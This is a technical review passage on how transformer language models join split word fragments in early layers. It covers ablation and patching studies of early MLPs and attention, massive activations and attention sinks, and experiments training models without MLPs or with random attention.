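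| Model | Positional encoding | Gap closed after layer 1 | 80% layer, two tokens | 80% layer, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | RoPE | 82.8% | 1 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | RoPE | 74.0% | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | RoPE | 62.2% | 3 | 6 |
| Llama2-7B | RoPE | 60.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia-1B | RoPE | 59.9% | 3 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RoPE | 51.9% | 2 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 | 17 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned | 25.8% | 7 | 11 |
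| OPT-6.7B | learned | 15.7% | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned | 4.0% | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 2.3% | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 2.3% | 7 | 17 |

Models with RoPE, which encodes relative positions, needed few layers, while models with learned vectors for absolute positions needed more. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. For two-token words, BLOOM fell between the two groups, but for four-token words it needed as many layers as GPT-2 XL.

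By the layer in the table, the stream at the last fragment contains enough information for later layers to recover the word, but the fragments may not be fully joined yet. A low value can also mean that later heads still read the first fragment from its own position and overwrite the patch. A separate experiment supports this interpretation for the models with learned positions. Changing the stream at the first fragment affected their results until layers 5 to 8, compared with layer 1 or 2 in the RoPE models.

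Among the properties that Busigin and Pinter compared, only positional encoding separates the two groups. GPT-J and GPT-Neo had the same training data and tokenizer but use different positional encodings, and they fall into different groups. They also differ in size, and GPT-J has parallel blocks, but Llama2-7B is also fast and has sequential blocks. Positional encoding is therefore the most likely cause, though a comparison of twelve models from eight families can't rule out another difference between the groups. Training otherwise identical models with different encodings would be a stronger test.

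They suggest that a head with relative positions can pick out the previous token in one step, whereas a model with absolute positions must first work out which token that is. They haven't tested this. Kamoda and colleagues' results complicate the explanation, because the first attention block of GPT-2 small, which uses absolute positions, already favours nearby tokens. But favouring the last few tokens may still be too imprecise to bring in the right word fragment in one step.

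The short test inputs may also have contributed, since Busigin and Pinter ran each split word by itself after a start token. In GPT-2 small, the first position vector has an unusually large spread, which Kamoda and colleagues link to high attention on the first token when there is little other text. If the larger GPT-2 models behave the same way, their heads might attend less to the first fragment in these tests than in a normal document. Repeating the patches inside longer texts would show how much this matters.

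### Artificial splits and real words

Busigin and Pinter did test one result in natural text. They averaged the layer 2 vectors of the most and least successful splits in Llama2-7B and used the difference between the averages as a probe. The probe separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.91 on held-out words in Wikipedia sentences. The test left out the middle 60 percent of words, which would have been harder to classify. It shows that early layers contain a signal of success in real sentences, but not that the same heads and MLPs produce it.

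The paired experiments used only English words that have their own token, and the researchers split these words artificially. A low canonicity score also doesn't rule out success, since a model could represent a word in a different direction and still use it correctly. This may be why some splits with very low canonicity still led to the same prediction as the intact word.

The splits are unusual. Llama's tokenizer normally gives "poor" as one token, so the model would rarely, if ever, have seen it spelled "po" + "or" in training. Which splits succeed also has little to do with how people would divide a word. "Sh" + "own" scored 0.96 and "show" + "n" only 0.29, and "ad" + "vanced" likewise scored higher than "advance" + "d".

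The tokenizer always splits a name such as "Libertarian" in the same way, so a model has many chances to learn that particular pair of tokens. Its MLPs might store such a pair directly but handle "po" + "or" by some more general means. *From Tokens to Words* and Feucht and colleagues studied naturally split words, but neither used paired patches to separate attention from the MLP. The division of work in Llama2-7B is therefore still a hypothesis for the rare words and names that depend most on detokenization.

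## What breaks when an early MLP is removed

Removing an early MLP harms more than the model's handling of words split into several tokens. Without MLP0, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in Wang and colleagues' sentences, even though every name was a single token and there were no fragments to join. Other researchers have removed layers, MLPs or attention blocks one at a time from many trained models and measured the damage on ordinary text. Removing an early layer usually does some of the most damage. To tell whether early MLPs do much of the model's computation, we also need to know what else breaks when they are removed.

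### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and ran them on a million tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. They deleted a layer by zeroing the output of both its attention block and its MLP, so the residual stream passed through unchanged. In a second experiment they swapped neighbouring layers, so both still ran but in the wrong order.

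Deleting one layer or swapping two typically left the models with 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Without the first layer, however, the models spread their probability over a very large number of tokens, and their predictions became nearly useless.

Swapping the first two layers was also catastrophic, even though a swap removes no weights. After the swap, layer 1 receives raw embeddings, and layer 0 receives a stream that layer 1 has already changed. A model can therefore fail badly just because its layers get inputs they never had in training. Deleting layer 0 also gives later layers unfamiliar inputs, so the size of the damage doesn't measure how much layer 0 contributes.

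From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models process text in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | combines nearby tokens into words and names | great sensitivity to deletion and swapping; attention mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | builds up information about the meaning of the text | classifiers can read more and more from the stream, but it contains little about the next token |
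| Prediction ensembling | turns this information into candidate next tokens | many neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | removes unlikely candidates | more neurons that lower scores than raise them |

Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and the evidence as tentative. The table is slightly misleading about the first stage. They attribute the damage at layer 0 to that layer being an extension of the embedding, especially in Pythia, which has parallel blocks, and they think tokens are joined immediately after it. So the largest deletion effect concerns the effective embedding, while the evidence for joining comes from earlier studies of neurons and from where the early heads attend. The deletion tests averaged over all kinds of tokens and didn't compare split words with whole ones.

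Other models show a similar pattern. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) calls certain early layers "cornerstone layers" because removing one of them can reduce performance on test questions to nearly random guessing, while removing most other layers has little effect. These layers contribute more in some models than in others. *ShortGPT* (2024) found that in Llama2-7B and the mainly Chinese model Baichuan2-7B, the layers that can be removed with the least harm are in the middle and later parts of the model, while the initial layers and the last one matter more.

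### Removing only the MLP

All of these experiments removed attention and the MLP together. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, removed only the MLP, one layer at a time, from a conventional transformer. The study measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss in nats. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Removing an MLP near either end of the model increased perplexity more than removing one in the middle.

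Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the U shape to disruption of the residual stream, and a model they designed gives some support for this. In that model, every MLP takes only the current token's embedding as input, so removing one MLP doesn't change the input of any other. Removing an MLP still did the most damage in the first few layers, but the damage didn't rise again in the last layers.

This comparison also weakens the case that removing early MLPs does damage because they build words. The MLPs in the redesigned model read a single token's embedding, so they can't join it to another token, yet the early ones were still the most important. Removing an early MLP could therefore do large damage even if that MLP never combined two fragments. But the redesigned model may use its early MLPs differently from a conventional one.

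The other end of the U is easier to explain. *ShortGPT* removed parts of the last layer of Llama2-7B. Removing the attention block raised perplexity from 7.60 to 7.65. Removing the MLP instead raised it to 12.35, an increase in loss of about 0.49 nats over the intact model. The paper attributes this to the last MLP working as part of the step that turns the final vector into token scores. So a block can be hard to remove because of its position, and this applies to the first layer as much as to the last.

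*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) found a smaller effect in GPT-2 small. Zeroing the MLP of layer 11, the last layer, raised perplexity on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text from 32.3 to 37.7, an increase in loss of about 0.15 nats. Balogh did not remove an early MLP for comparison, but he did show that the damage can vary widely between positions. Seven neurons in this MLP are active for most tokens. Removing the MLP raised perplexity by 43.3 percent at the 2 percent of positions where all seven were inactive, compared with 10.1 percent where all seven were active. Damage from removing an early MLP could also be concentrated at certain positions, such as the last fragments of split words.

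The pattern is less clear in somewhat newer models. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025), in *PRAGWORLD*, zeroed one MLP at a time and asked the models yes-or-no questions about short conversations, such as whether someone had left oranges in the garage. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, removing an MLP lowered accuracy only in layers 2, 9 and 16, and raised it in seven other layers, including 5, 6 and 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the layers where removal lowered accuracy included 0, 3 and 13.

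These results are a poor guide to how much an MLP does in general. Vashistha and colleagues compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so a model could become much worse at predicting text and still get the same score. They also counted a layer as useful or harmful if accuracy changed at all. But the results do show that the U shape doesn't hold for every task, since the MLP that matters most can be in the middle of the model.

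### Image tokens in Gemma 4

*More Bits Won't Fix It* (Lee, 2026) provides one of the few sets of exact numbers for a current model, although its subject is why rounding errors corrupted the training of Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. The 12-billion-parameter version has 48 layers and no separate vision encoder. It cuts an image into patches and feeds a vector for each patch into the language model, as if it were a token.

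Lee gave this model CT scans with a marked liver lesion and measured the loss on the correct location for 80 lesions. The intact model's loss was 0.653. He then set MLP outputs to zero in groups of three layers, usually only at the image tokens.

| MLPs zeroed | Tokens affected | Change in loss | Answers that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 4–6 | image | +0.621 | 80 of 80 |
| Layers 10–12 | image | +0.082 | 58 of 80 |
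| Layers 13–15 | image | +0.011 | 38 of 80 |
| Layers 19–21 | image | +0.044 | 49 of 80 |
| Layers 28–30 | image | −0.045 | 23 of 80 |
| Layers 40–42 | image | +0.377 | 80 of 80 |
| Layers 19–21 | text | +0.678 | 80 of 80 |

If the loss is an average per token, as is usual, removing the MLPs of layers 4 to 6 nearly halved the typical probability of the right token, while removing those of layers 13 to 15 lowered it by about 1 percent. A change that makes all 80 answers worse isn't chance, even though the sample is small. The more serious limit on generalization is that all the answers come from one task and from a model that Lee had not yet trained on that task.

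The last row of the table shows why calling an MLP unimportant can be misleading. In layers 19 to 21, the model barely needed the MLPs at image tokens, which made up most of each prompt, but the same MLPs were essential at text tokens. This may be partly because the answer is also text. Removing an MLP at text tokens affects the positions where the model makes its predictions, while a change at an image token can affect the answer only through attention.

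Removing several MLPs together can also have a different effect from removing each one alone. At image tokens, removing the MLPs of layers 19, 20 and 21 one at a time changed the loss by +0.003, −0.058 and −0.002. These changes add up to a small improvement, but removing all three together raised the loss by 0.044. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small, which still worked after they removed any one of its later MLPs, but not after they removed all of them.

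The evidence from Gemma 4 applies to words only by analogy. Lee didn't remove the MLPs of layers 0 to 3, or any early MLP at text tokens. Like a word fragment, an image patch means little by itself, so early layers might combine patches as they combine fragments. But because the model has no vision encoder, its early layers probably also have to do basic visual processing that has no counterpart in text.

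### Early attention is critical too

Removing the first attention block also does great damage. Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, removed the attention block from one layer of GPT-2 at a time and measured perplexity on four text collections. Removing the first block raised perplexity far more than removing any later one. They got the same result with the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter versions.

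Kim and colleagues also measured how sensitive the model is to small changes in each attention block's output, and it was again most sensitive to changes in the first block. This is weaker evidence, since some of the sensitivity follows from position alone, as a change in layer 0 passes through every later layer. Lad and colleagues also found that MLP outputs grow with depth, and if the residual stream has a small norm near the start, a change of a given size is a larger fraction of it there.

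Kim and colleagues also hid each attention block's output from the MLP in the same layer, while still adding it to the residual stream as usual. This left MLP0 with only the current token. The model did much better than with no attention at all, but clearly worse than normal. Because they changed every layer at once, we can't tell how much of the remaining damage came from MLP0 losing access to earlier tokens.

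The sizes of the outputs aren't evidence for the MLP either. Lad and colleagues found that attention blocks in the first few layers write larger vectors than MLPs do, and that the heads there give more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do. This fits the idea that early heads combine word fragments. However, later layers may not use a large output.

Across a whole model, attention may be easier to prune than MLPs. Lad and colleagues cite research in which a language model could lose about 70 percent of its attention heads or about 20 percent of its MLPs with little effect on performance. Attention has a third of the parameters in a standard layer, so those cuts remove about 23 and 13 percent of the layers' parameters, respectively. But we can learn little from these figures about the first layers, because such pruning may leave those layers alone.

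These losses can show that a block is necessary for a result, but not how much each block contributes when two depend on each other. Suppose a model recognises "Libertarian" only if a head copies "Liber" to the position of "tarian" and an MLP then detects the pair. Removing either block destroys the whole result, so by this measure each would be responsible for 100 percent of it.

### How zeroing an output affects everything after it

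Setting an MLP's output to zero can also change how later blocks receive information that the MLP did not contribute to, because layer normalization rescales the whole residual stream.

Suppose MLP0 adds 10 in one direction for every token, and 1 in a second direction that depends on the token. Another block adds 1 in a third direction. The stream is then $(10, 1, 1)$, with length 10.1, and dividing by this length leaves about 0.1 in the third direction. If an experimenter zeroes MLP0's output, the stream becomes $(0, 0, 1)$, and normalization leaves 1 in the third direction. Later layers now get the other block's signal at about ten times its usual strength, which they were not trained on.

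Mean ablation is milder here. If the token-specific part averages out to zero, the stream becomes $(10, 0, 1)$, with a length of 10.05. After dividing by that length, the third number is still about 0.1, and later layers lose only what MLP0 wrote about this token. Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation to compare deleting a layer with swapping it. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes their results for layer 0 harder to interpret.

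### Massive activations and attention sinks

In many current models, a few early MLPs add very large values to the residual stream that aren't about words. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied these values, called massive activations, in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They are several orders of magnitude larger than typical entries of the stream. They appear in only a few dimensions and at a few tokens, almost always the first token of the text or a delimiter such as a full stop or a line break.

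One or two early MLPs produce them. In Llama2-7B it is MLP1, and in Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, it is the MLP of layer 6. Both models have gated MLPs. For a few neurons in these blocks, the two measurements that the neuron multiplies are nearly the same, so the product is close to a square. If $s$ is the direction they both measure and $h$ the normalized input, the MLP's output in an affected dimension is approximately

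$$\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is very large. An input that points twice as far along $s$ produces four times the output. Most tokens hardly point in this direction at all. The first token does because it can attend only to itself, so early attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text, and this map turns the vector towards $s$. In Llama2-7B, 99.65 percent of vocabulary entries produce massive activations when they come first.

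The large outputs depend on a few unusually large entries in the MLP's output matrix. Yu and colleagues had observed such entries, also called super weights, in 2024.

After normalization, the few huge entries dominate the vector, so later attention blocks receive almost the same input from the first token of one text as from a full stop in another. Many heads use this nearly constant vector as an attention sink, a default place for their attention weight when there is nothing useful to copy. Sun and colleagues found that the massive entries stay in the stream through the middle layers, until one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding their negatives.

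Losing an attention sink could do widespread damage. If a head gives the first token a score of 5 and ten other tokens a score of 0, the first token gets $e^5/(e^5+10)$, or 94 percent of the weight, and the head copies little from the others. If the first token's score also drops to 0, the other ten get 91 percent of the weight, and the head writes a mixture of their contents into the stream. Heads in other layers may do the same at every position in the text.

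Sun and colleagues also trained models with other kinds of normalization, and these models predicted text about as well with much smaller activations. Language models don't need massive activations, but a model that developed them during training may still break when an experimenter removes them.

This is a serious problem for experiments that zero an early MLP at every position, because they remove massive activations along with anything the MLP does for words. Removing the first attention block raises the same problem, since that block helps turn the first token towards $s$. Some of the damage from removing late MLPs could have a related cause. In Llama2-7B, the MLP of layer 30 cancels the massive activations, so removing it would leave them in place up to the output. No experiment has yet shown how much of the U-shaped damage comes from disrupting how massive activations are created or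 cancelled.

Mean ablation can have the same problem. Suppose an MLP writes 3,000 in some dimension at the first token and almost nothing at the other 999 tokens of a text. The average over all positions is about 3, so mean ablation would write 3 everywhere, removing the massive activation just as zero ablation would. Taking a separate average for each position avoids this, because the value at the first token is nearly the same in every text.

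The objection mostly does not apply to one result on split words. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, removing MLP1, which produces the massive activations in Llama2-7B, lowered canonicity the most. But they zeroed its output only at the last fragment of each word, so the start token before the word kept its massive activation. The drop therefore probably comes from something MLP1 does at the fragment itself, though zeroing could still have disturbed the normalization there.

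### Separating lost words from other damage

An experimenter who wants to measure word-building should thus begin by leaving the first token and the delimiters alone. The next step is to compare split words with words that need no joining. Let $L$ be the average loss on the token after a word, and $L^{\text{abl}}$ the same loss when the MLP's output at the word's last token is missing. The damage specific to split words is then

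$$\big(L^{\text{abl}}_{\text{split}} - L_{\text{split}}\big) - \big(L^{\text{abl}}_{\text{whole}} - L_{\text{whole}}\big).$$

If removing an early MLP raised the loss on the next token by 0.9 nats after words split into several tokens and by 0.6 nats after single-token words, only the 0.3-nat difference would be possible evidence that the MLP helps combine tokens into words. The other 0.6 nats would reflect damage common to all tokens, such as the loss of their effective embeddings. For the comparison to be fair, the two groups of words would have to be similar in frequency and in how predictable the next token is. Split words are usually rarer, and a model may depend more on its MLPs for any rare word.

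Replacing the MLP's output with a realistic one is a more precise test than removing it. At "tarian" in "Libertarian", an experimenter could insert the same MLP's output at "tarian" in "vegetarian", assuming the tokenizer splits both words before that ending. The replacement has a normal size and comes from the same current token, so normalization and the effective embedding change very little, but it contains nothing specific to "Liber". If the model then continued as though the word were "vegetarian", or no longer identified the word, the MLP's original output must have carried information about the combination.

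Busigin and Pinter's patches between words with the same last fragment come close to this design. The largest effect of any single MLP in those patches was 28 percent of the gap. That is much smaller than the damage from deleting an early layer, but it is a better estimate of what one MLP contributes to telling such words apart, even if attention had already supplied part of that information.

One could test whether the MLP itself combines the fragments by replacing it with the linear map that best predicts its output. Such a map can still pass on separate contributions from "Liber" and "tarian", but it can't detect the pair. Balogh fitted such maps to every MLP in GPT-2 small. The average distance between the real output and the linear prediction was 8 to 12 in layers 0 to 3 and 44 in layer 11. The early distances may be smaller only because the early outputs are smaller, so they don't show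 that the early MLPs are nearly linear. Even a small deviation could be the part that identifies a word.

In a model with massive activations, the experimenter would have to keep the MLP's real output at the first token, since a linear map can't reproduce the squaring that creates those activations. Whole words would again be the comparison, because MLP0 and MLP1 may also transform single tokens nonlinearly. If the linear version harmed the model much more on split words than on whole ones, that would be good evidence that the model relies on the MLP to detect the combination.

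## Whether a model can be trained without MLPs

When experimenters remove an early MLP from a trained model, the other blocks can't adjust to its absence. If the model had been trained without that MLP, another block might have learned to perform the same function. Ablation therefore can't show whether transformers need MLPs, and some researchers have trained models without them.

Several of these researchers see the MLP mainly as useful capacity. Ndubuaku and colleagues call it "parameter capacity attached to a write path", meaning weights that can add to the residual stream. They think a model should lose little without MLPs if it has the same number of weights in another form. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026), which also uses an attention-only model, adds that attention is itself highly nonlinear. If this view is right, early MLPs may build words from fragments in models that have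 them without being necessary for the task.

### Persistent vectors and shared MLPs

An early attempt to remove the MLP came from Facebook. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, started from the similarity between an MLP and attention. If a softmax replaces the ReLU, the MLP becomes

$$\sum_k a_k\, w^{\text{out}}_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp(w^{\text{in}}_k \cdot x)}{\sum_m \exp(w^{\text{in}}_m \cdot x)} .$$

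An MLP layer can be treated as attention over a fixed list of keys and values. "Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory" therefore removed the MLPs and gave every attention head a list of extra key-value pairs, called persistent vectors. The model learns these vectors in training, and they are the same for every text. Each head divides its attention between them and the tokens in the context.

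A head of this kind can detect a pair of fragments. Suppose one persistent key gets a score of 3 for each half of "Libertarian" present in the stream at "tarian", and the exponentials of all other scores add up to 100. With both halves present, the key gets $e^6/(e^6+100)$, or 80 percent of the attention. With only one, it gets 17 percent. However, an earlier layer must already have brought "Liber" into the stream at "tarian", because the head computes its query before anything in its own layer writes to the stream. Parallel blocks have the same restriction.

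Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the design mostly on models that predict text one character at a time. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, their large model, with 114 million parameters, reached 0.98 bits per character, the same score as a conventional transformer with 209 million. Character-level models have to build every word from single letters, so they depend on joining tokens more than models with larger tokens do.

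Without the persistent vectors, the model performed poorly, but it also had about two thirds fewer parameters, so its smaller size could have been the cause. The vectors do much the same work as MLP neurons, so although the experiment shows that this work doesn't need a separate block, it doesn't show that a model can do without the work.

Another approach keeps the MLP but uses the same one in many layers. In *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need*, Pires, Lopes and colleagues (2023) trained translation models with a six-layer encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a six-layer decoder, which writes the German one. They measured quality in BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation.

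| MLPs in the translation model | Parameters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One in each layer | 228 million | 35.6 |
| None in the decoder | 178 million | 35.2 |
| None in the encoder | 178 million | 34.7 |
| None anywhere | 127 million | 33.5 |
| One shared by all encoder layers, none in the decoder | 136 million | 35.3 |
| The same, but twelve times as wide | 228 million | 36.5 |

The model with one wide MLP did better than the standard model of the same size. A separate MLP in each layer is therefore unnecessary for this task, and the total number of weights seems to matter more. Sharing attention weights between layers did much more harm than sharing the MLP. In a decoder-only model, which is closer to a language model, the wide shared MLP improved the score from 35.8 to 36.1.

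But the shared MLP still runs in every encoder layer, including the first. It could extend the token embeddings there and do something else in later layers, where its input is different. The model without any MLPs is a closer test of whether they are necessary, but it had 44 percent fewer parameters than the standard model.

### Equal depth, equal compute and equal size

*Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (2026) describes the same problem in models that find objects in images. Removing four MLPs from such a model reduces its trainable parameters from 4.74 million to 2.64 million. If the smaller model does worse, the reason may be the missing MLPs or simply its smaller size.

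Removing the MLPs from a language model also reduces the computation per token and the number of nonlinear steps. No single comparison can hold all of these constant, so Ndubuaku and colleagues compared their attention-only model with three standard models, each of which matched it in one respect. The attention-only model had 20 layers of width 512 and 24.1 million parameters, and used about 0.40 billion arithmetic operations per token in training. All four models trained on 105 billion tokens of synthetic text rich in step-by-step reasoning.

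| Standard model | Matches in | Parameters | Operations per token | Lead over attention-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | depth | 87.1 million | 0.72 billion | 0.470 nats |
| 9 layers | training compute | 43 million | 0.39 billion | 0.263 nats |
| 4 layers | parameters | 24.1 million | 0.20 billion | about 0.0055 nats |

The simplest comparison keeps the depth equal and only removes the MLPs. The standard model gave the right token about 60 percent more probability on average, but it also had 3.6 times as many parameters.

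At equal compute, the standard model's lead corresponds to about 30 percent more probability on the correct next token. This comparison matters to anyone with a fixed training budget, but it favours the standard model, which can have 1.8 times as many parameters for the same computation. The difference arises because attention uses computation to compare positions, and that step has no weights.

The lead almost disappears when the models are the same size. One standard layer has as many parameters as five attention-only layers, because the MLPs here are gated and have three matrices, while pairs of heads share their keys and values. Four standard layers are therefore the same size as twenty attention-only layers. A difference of 0.0055 nats changes the probability of the right token by about half a percent.

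To make the comparison fair, Ndubuaku and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for each architecture. With their main optimizer, the best rate for the standard model was twice that for the attention-only one. They also trained three pairs of models with different random starting weights. In two pairs, the standard model led by 0.0055 and 0.0054 nats. In the third, it became unstable near the end of training and finished 0.049 nats behind. Which architecture comes out ahead at equal size therefore depends on whether one counts that run, but the difference is small compared with the gaps of 0.26 and 0.47 nats.

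The gap also shrank with longer training, from 0.046 nats in models trained on 5 billion tokens to 0.019 in models trained on 30 billion. With training fixed at 31.5 billion tokens, it stayed near 0.02 nats for models with 16 to 57 million parameters outside the embedding table. In the smallest pair, the attention-only model had the lower loss, but the model with MLPs had only two layers.

The shape of the standard model is a weaker point in the experiment's design. Ndubuaku and colleagues tried several depths for the attention-only model at a fixed size and found that 20 layers worked best. They gave the standard model four layers to make the sizes equal, and they report no similar search for it. A standard model with narrower MLPs and perhaps eight layers might have done better, which would have widened the gap at equal size.

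### Where the remaining gap lies

Each document in the training data consists of a question, a reasoning trace and an answer, so Ndubuaku and colleagues could measure the gap in each part. After 105 billion tokens, the attention-only model was 0.038 nats worse on question tokens but slightly better on the reasoning (by 0.004) and the answers (by 0.007). Questions come first, so the model has little earlier text to use and must rely more on what is stored in its weights. Question tokens make up only 5.8 percent of the total, so the deficit there has little effect on the average.

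The researchers had instead predicted that the gap would be largest on answers that require memorized facts. They arrived at the explanation about missing context after seeing the results. Almost all the documents in the sample for this analysis were ones both models had seen in training, and the researchers didn't keep the data needed to estimate the uncertainty.

They then tested the new explanation on educational web text, which contains more facts and less step-by-step reasoning. Before training, they recorded a prediction that the gap at equal size would be between 0.02 and 0.05 nats, and they measured 0.040. This is better evidence than the breakdown by document part, because the result could have contradicted the explanation. But the web-text models trained on only 31.5 billion tokens, and at that stage the gap on the original data was already about 0.02 nats. At the same stage of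 training, then, the gap was about twice as large on web text, and this comparison rests on a single pair of models.

Two benchmarks partly support the explanation. On SciQ, a set of science questions that come with a supporting passage, the attention-only model answered 74.2 percent correctly and the standard model of equal size 66.1 percent. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the standard model scored 13.4 percent and the attention-only model 11.1 percent. Ndubuaku and colleagues attribute the standard model's lead on LAMBADA to stored knowledge, since the passages are unlike the training text. However, the standard model with 87 million parameters also scored only 11.1 percent on LAMBADA, although it had by far the lowest loss. After training on web text, the attention-only model did better than the standard model of equal size on LAMBADA as well.

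Changes in the weights during training may indicate where an attention-only model stores facts. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix acts strongly. In standard models, the stable rank of the MLP's output matrix grew through most of training. In attention-only models, the stable rank of the attention output matrix $W_O$ grew this way instead. The stable rank of the query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training in both kinds of model. This fits the idea that a model without MLPs stores facts in whatever matrix can write to the residual stream, though stable rank doesn't directly measure stored facts.

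### Consequences for word-building

None of these measurements separated split words from whole ones. If the whole gap of 0.0055 nats came from one token in twenty, the loss on those tokens would be 0.11 nats higher, which could mean the attention-only model handles rare names worse. It might also join fragments differently, over several layers, using heads whose weights depend on both tokens. Comparing the two models' losses on the token after a split word would show whether the attention-only model has this weakness, and measuring canonicity in both would show how well each joins fragments.

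McDougall and colleagues suggest that MLP0 matters so much in GPT-2 because the input and output share an embedding table. Ndubuaku and colleagues' models also use a shared table, yet the attention-only version did almost as well as the standard model of the same size. So a shared table may make it useful to rework the embeddings early, but attention can apparently do enough of this.

For texts of 2,048 tokens, the attention-only model needs about twice as much computation per token as a model of equal size with MLPs. Ndubuaku and colleagues recommend it mainly for devices with little memory. The largest model in the study had 87 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2, and all the models scored at about chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ndubuaku and colleagues point out that if the MLPs' advantage lies in stored knowledge, the gap could widen in larger models trained on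 more factual text.

### Moving MLPs out of the first layers

For *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-type models on educational web text. They left the MLPs out of some layers and widened those in the others to keep the total number of parameters the same. The wide MLPs were in the first, middle or last part of the model and covered 10 to 90 percent of its layers.

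The table compares three layouts with the standard one in the largest models, which have 1.2 billion parameters and 40 layers. It shows each layout's average relative improvement across eight measures, and its improvement in perplexity on Wikipedia text alone.

| Layers with an MLP | Average improvement | Improvement in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0–27 | +0.69% | +0.30% |
| 6–33 | +1.29% | +1.09% |
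| 12–39 | +0.52% | −1.71% |

The best layout had no MLP in the first six layers. A model with none in the first twelve was still slightly better than the standard one on average, though its perplexity on Wikipedia text was only 1.71 percent worse, or about 0.017 nats. Removing the first MLPs from a model already trained with the usual layout does far more damage.

Early MLPs were dispensable in the smaller models, but the best layout varied. With 285 million parameters and 12 layers, the best model had no MLP in layers 0 and 1 and improved on the standard layout by 4.72 percent. With 570 million parameters and 24 layers, the best model had its MLPs in the middle 70 percent of layers. In a 40-layer model of the same size, putting them in the first 90 percent of layers improved on the standard layout by 3.41 percent, compared with 3.36 percent for the middle 70 percent. The middle layout beat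 the standard one at every size. Layouts with MLPs in only 10 or 30 percent of layers were usually worse than the standard one.

This result seriously challenges the claim that early MLPs have a special job. If a model needed an MLP in layer 0 or 1 to rework its embeddings or join word fragments, the middle layout should have failed. However, the middle layers got wider MLPs when the outer ones lost theirs, so a gain in the middle could have hidden a loss at the start. The result shows that these weights were more useful in the middle, but early MLPs may still do something in a model that has them.

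Someone who thinks MLPs build words could reply that the first available MLP does the job instead. In the best 1.2-billion-parameter model, this would be MLP6. Attention in layers 0 to 5 could bring information about "Liber" to "tarian", and MLP6 could then detect the pair. The 34 layers from there on could still use the result. This is plausible because, in Busigin and Pinter's comparison of models, GPT-2 Large and XL took several more layers than Llama2-7B to join two fragments and still handled split words. Similarly, storage appears to move to $W_O$ in attention-only models.

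Ikeda and colleagues did not test this reply. They measured benchmark scores and recall of facts, but not where the model joins tokens. No one else seems to have published a test, though it would not be hard to run one on their models. If MLP6 takes over joining tokens, zeroing it at the last fragment of split words should lower canonicity sharply, as zeroing MLP1 did in Llama2-7B. If attention takes over instead, canonicity should already be high before MLP6. A third possibility is that the model never joins fragments well but performs almost as well without doing so, which would mean that detokenization matters less than its early place in trained models suggests.

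The reply would also change the original claim. The function would belong to the first MLP that receives information about both fragments, whatever layer it is in, and that MLP would be early because of where designers put it.

### Trained MLPs with random attention

Researchers have also done the opposite experiment, training the MLPs while leaving attention partly or wholly random. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) compared a standard Llama-type model with three variants. The first keeps its query and key matrices at their random starting values. Its attention weights still depend on the text, but training can't shape them directly. In the second and most restricted variant, called MixiT, each head mixes positions using a random table that is the same for every text. The third trains attention but leaves the MLP weights random.

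| Task | Standard | Random queries and keys | Fixed random mixing | Random MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value listed in the prompt | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% | 100% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% | 99.89% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% | – |
| Memorizing random pairs (bits per trained parameter) | 2.98 | 2.25 | 2.18 | 1.13 |
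| Loss on Wikipedia text | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 | – |
| Loss on educational web text | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 | – |

A dash marks a combination that the main results leave out. Higher values are better except for the loss.

Tasks that involve looking something up in the context need attention that responds to the text. With fixed mixing, the model can't search for a matching token, so it can't form induction heads. It can form them with random queries and keys, apparently because training adjusts the vectors that go into the random matrices. Addition and review sentiment don't require this kind of search, and fixed mixing was enough for both.

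The memorization task is closest to what an MLP would have to do to recognise words. The model had to learn 262,144 random pairs of a key and a number. It got 19 percent right with random MLPs and 67 percent with fixed mixing. The variants had different numbers of trainable weights, but the one with trained MLPs still stored about twice as many bits per trained parameter. This fits Ndubuaku and colleagues' finding that attention-only models are weakest where the context doesn't help. The standard model stored more per parameter than any variant, so attention and MLP blocks seem to work together even on pure memorization.

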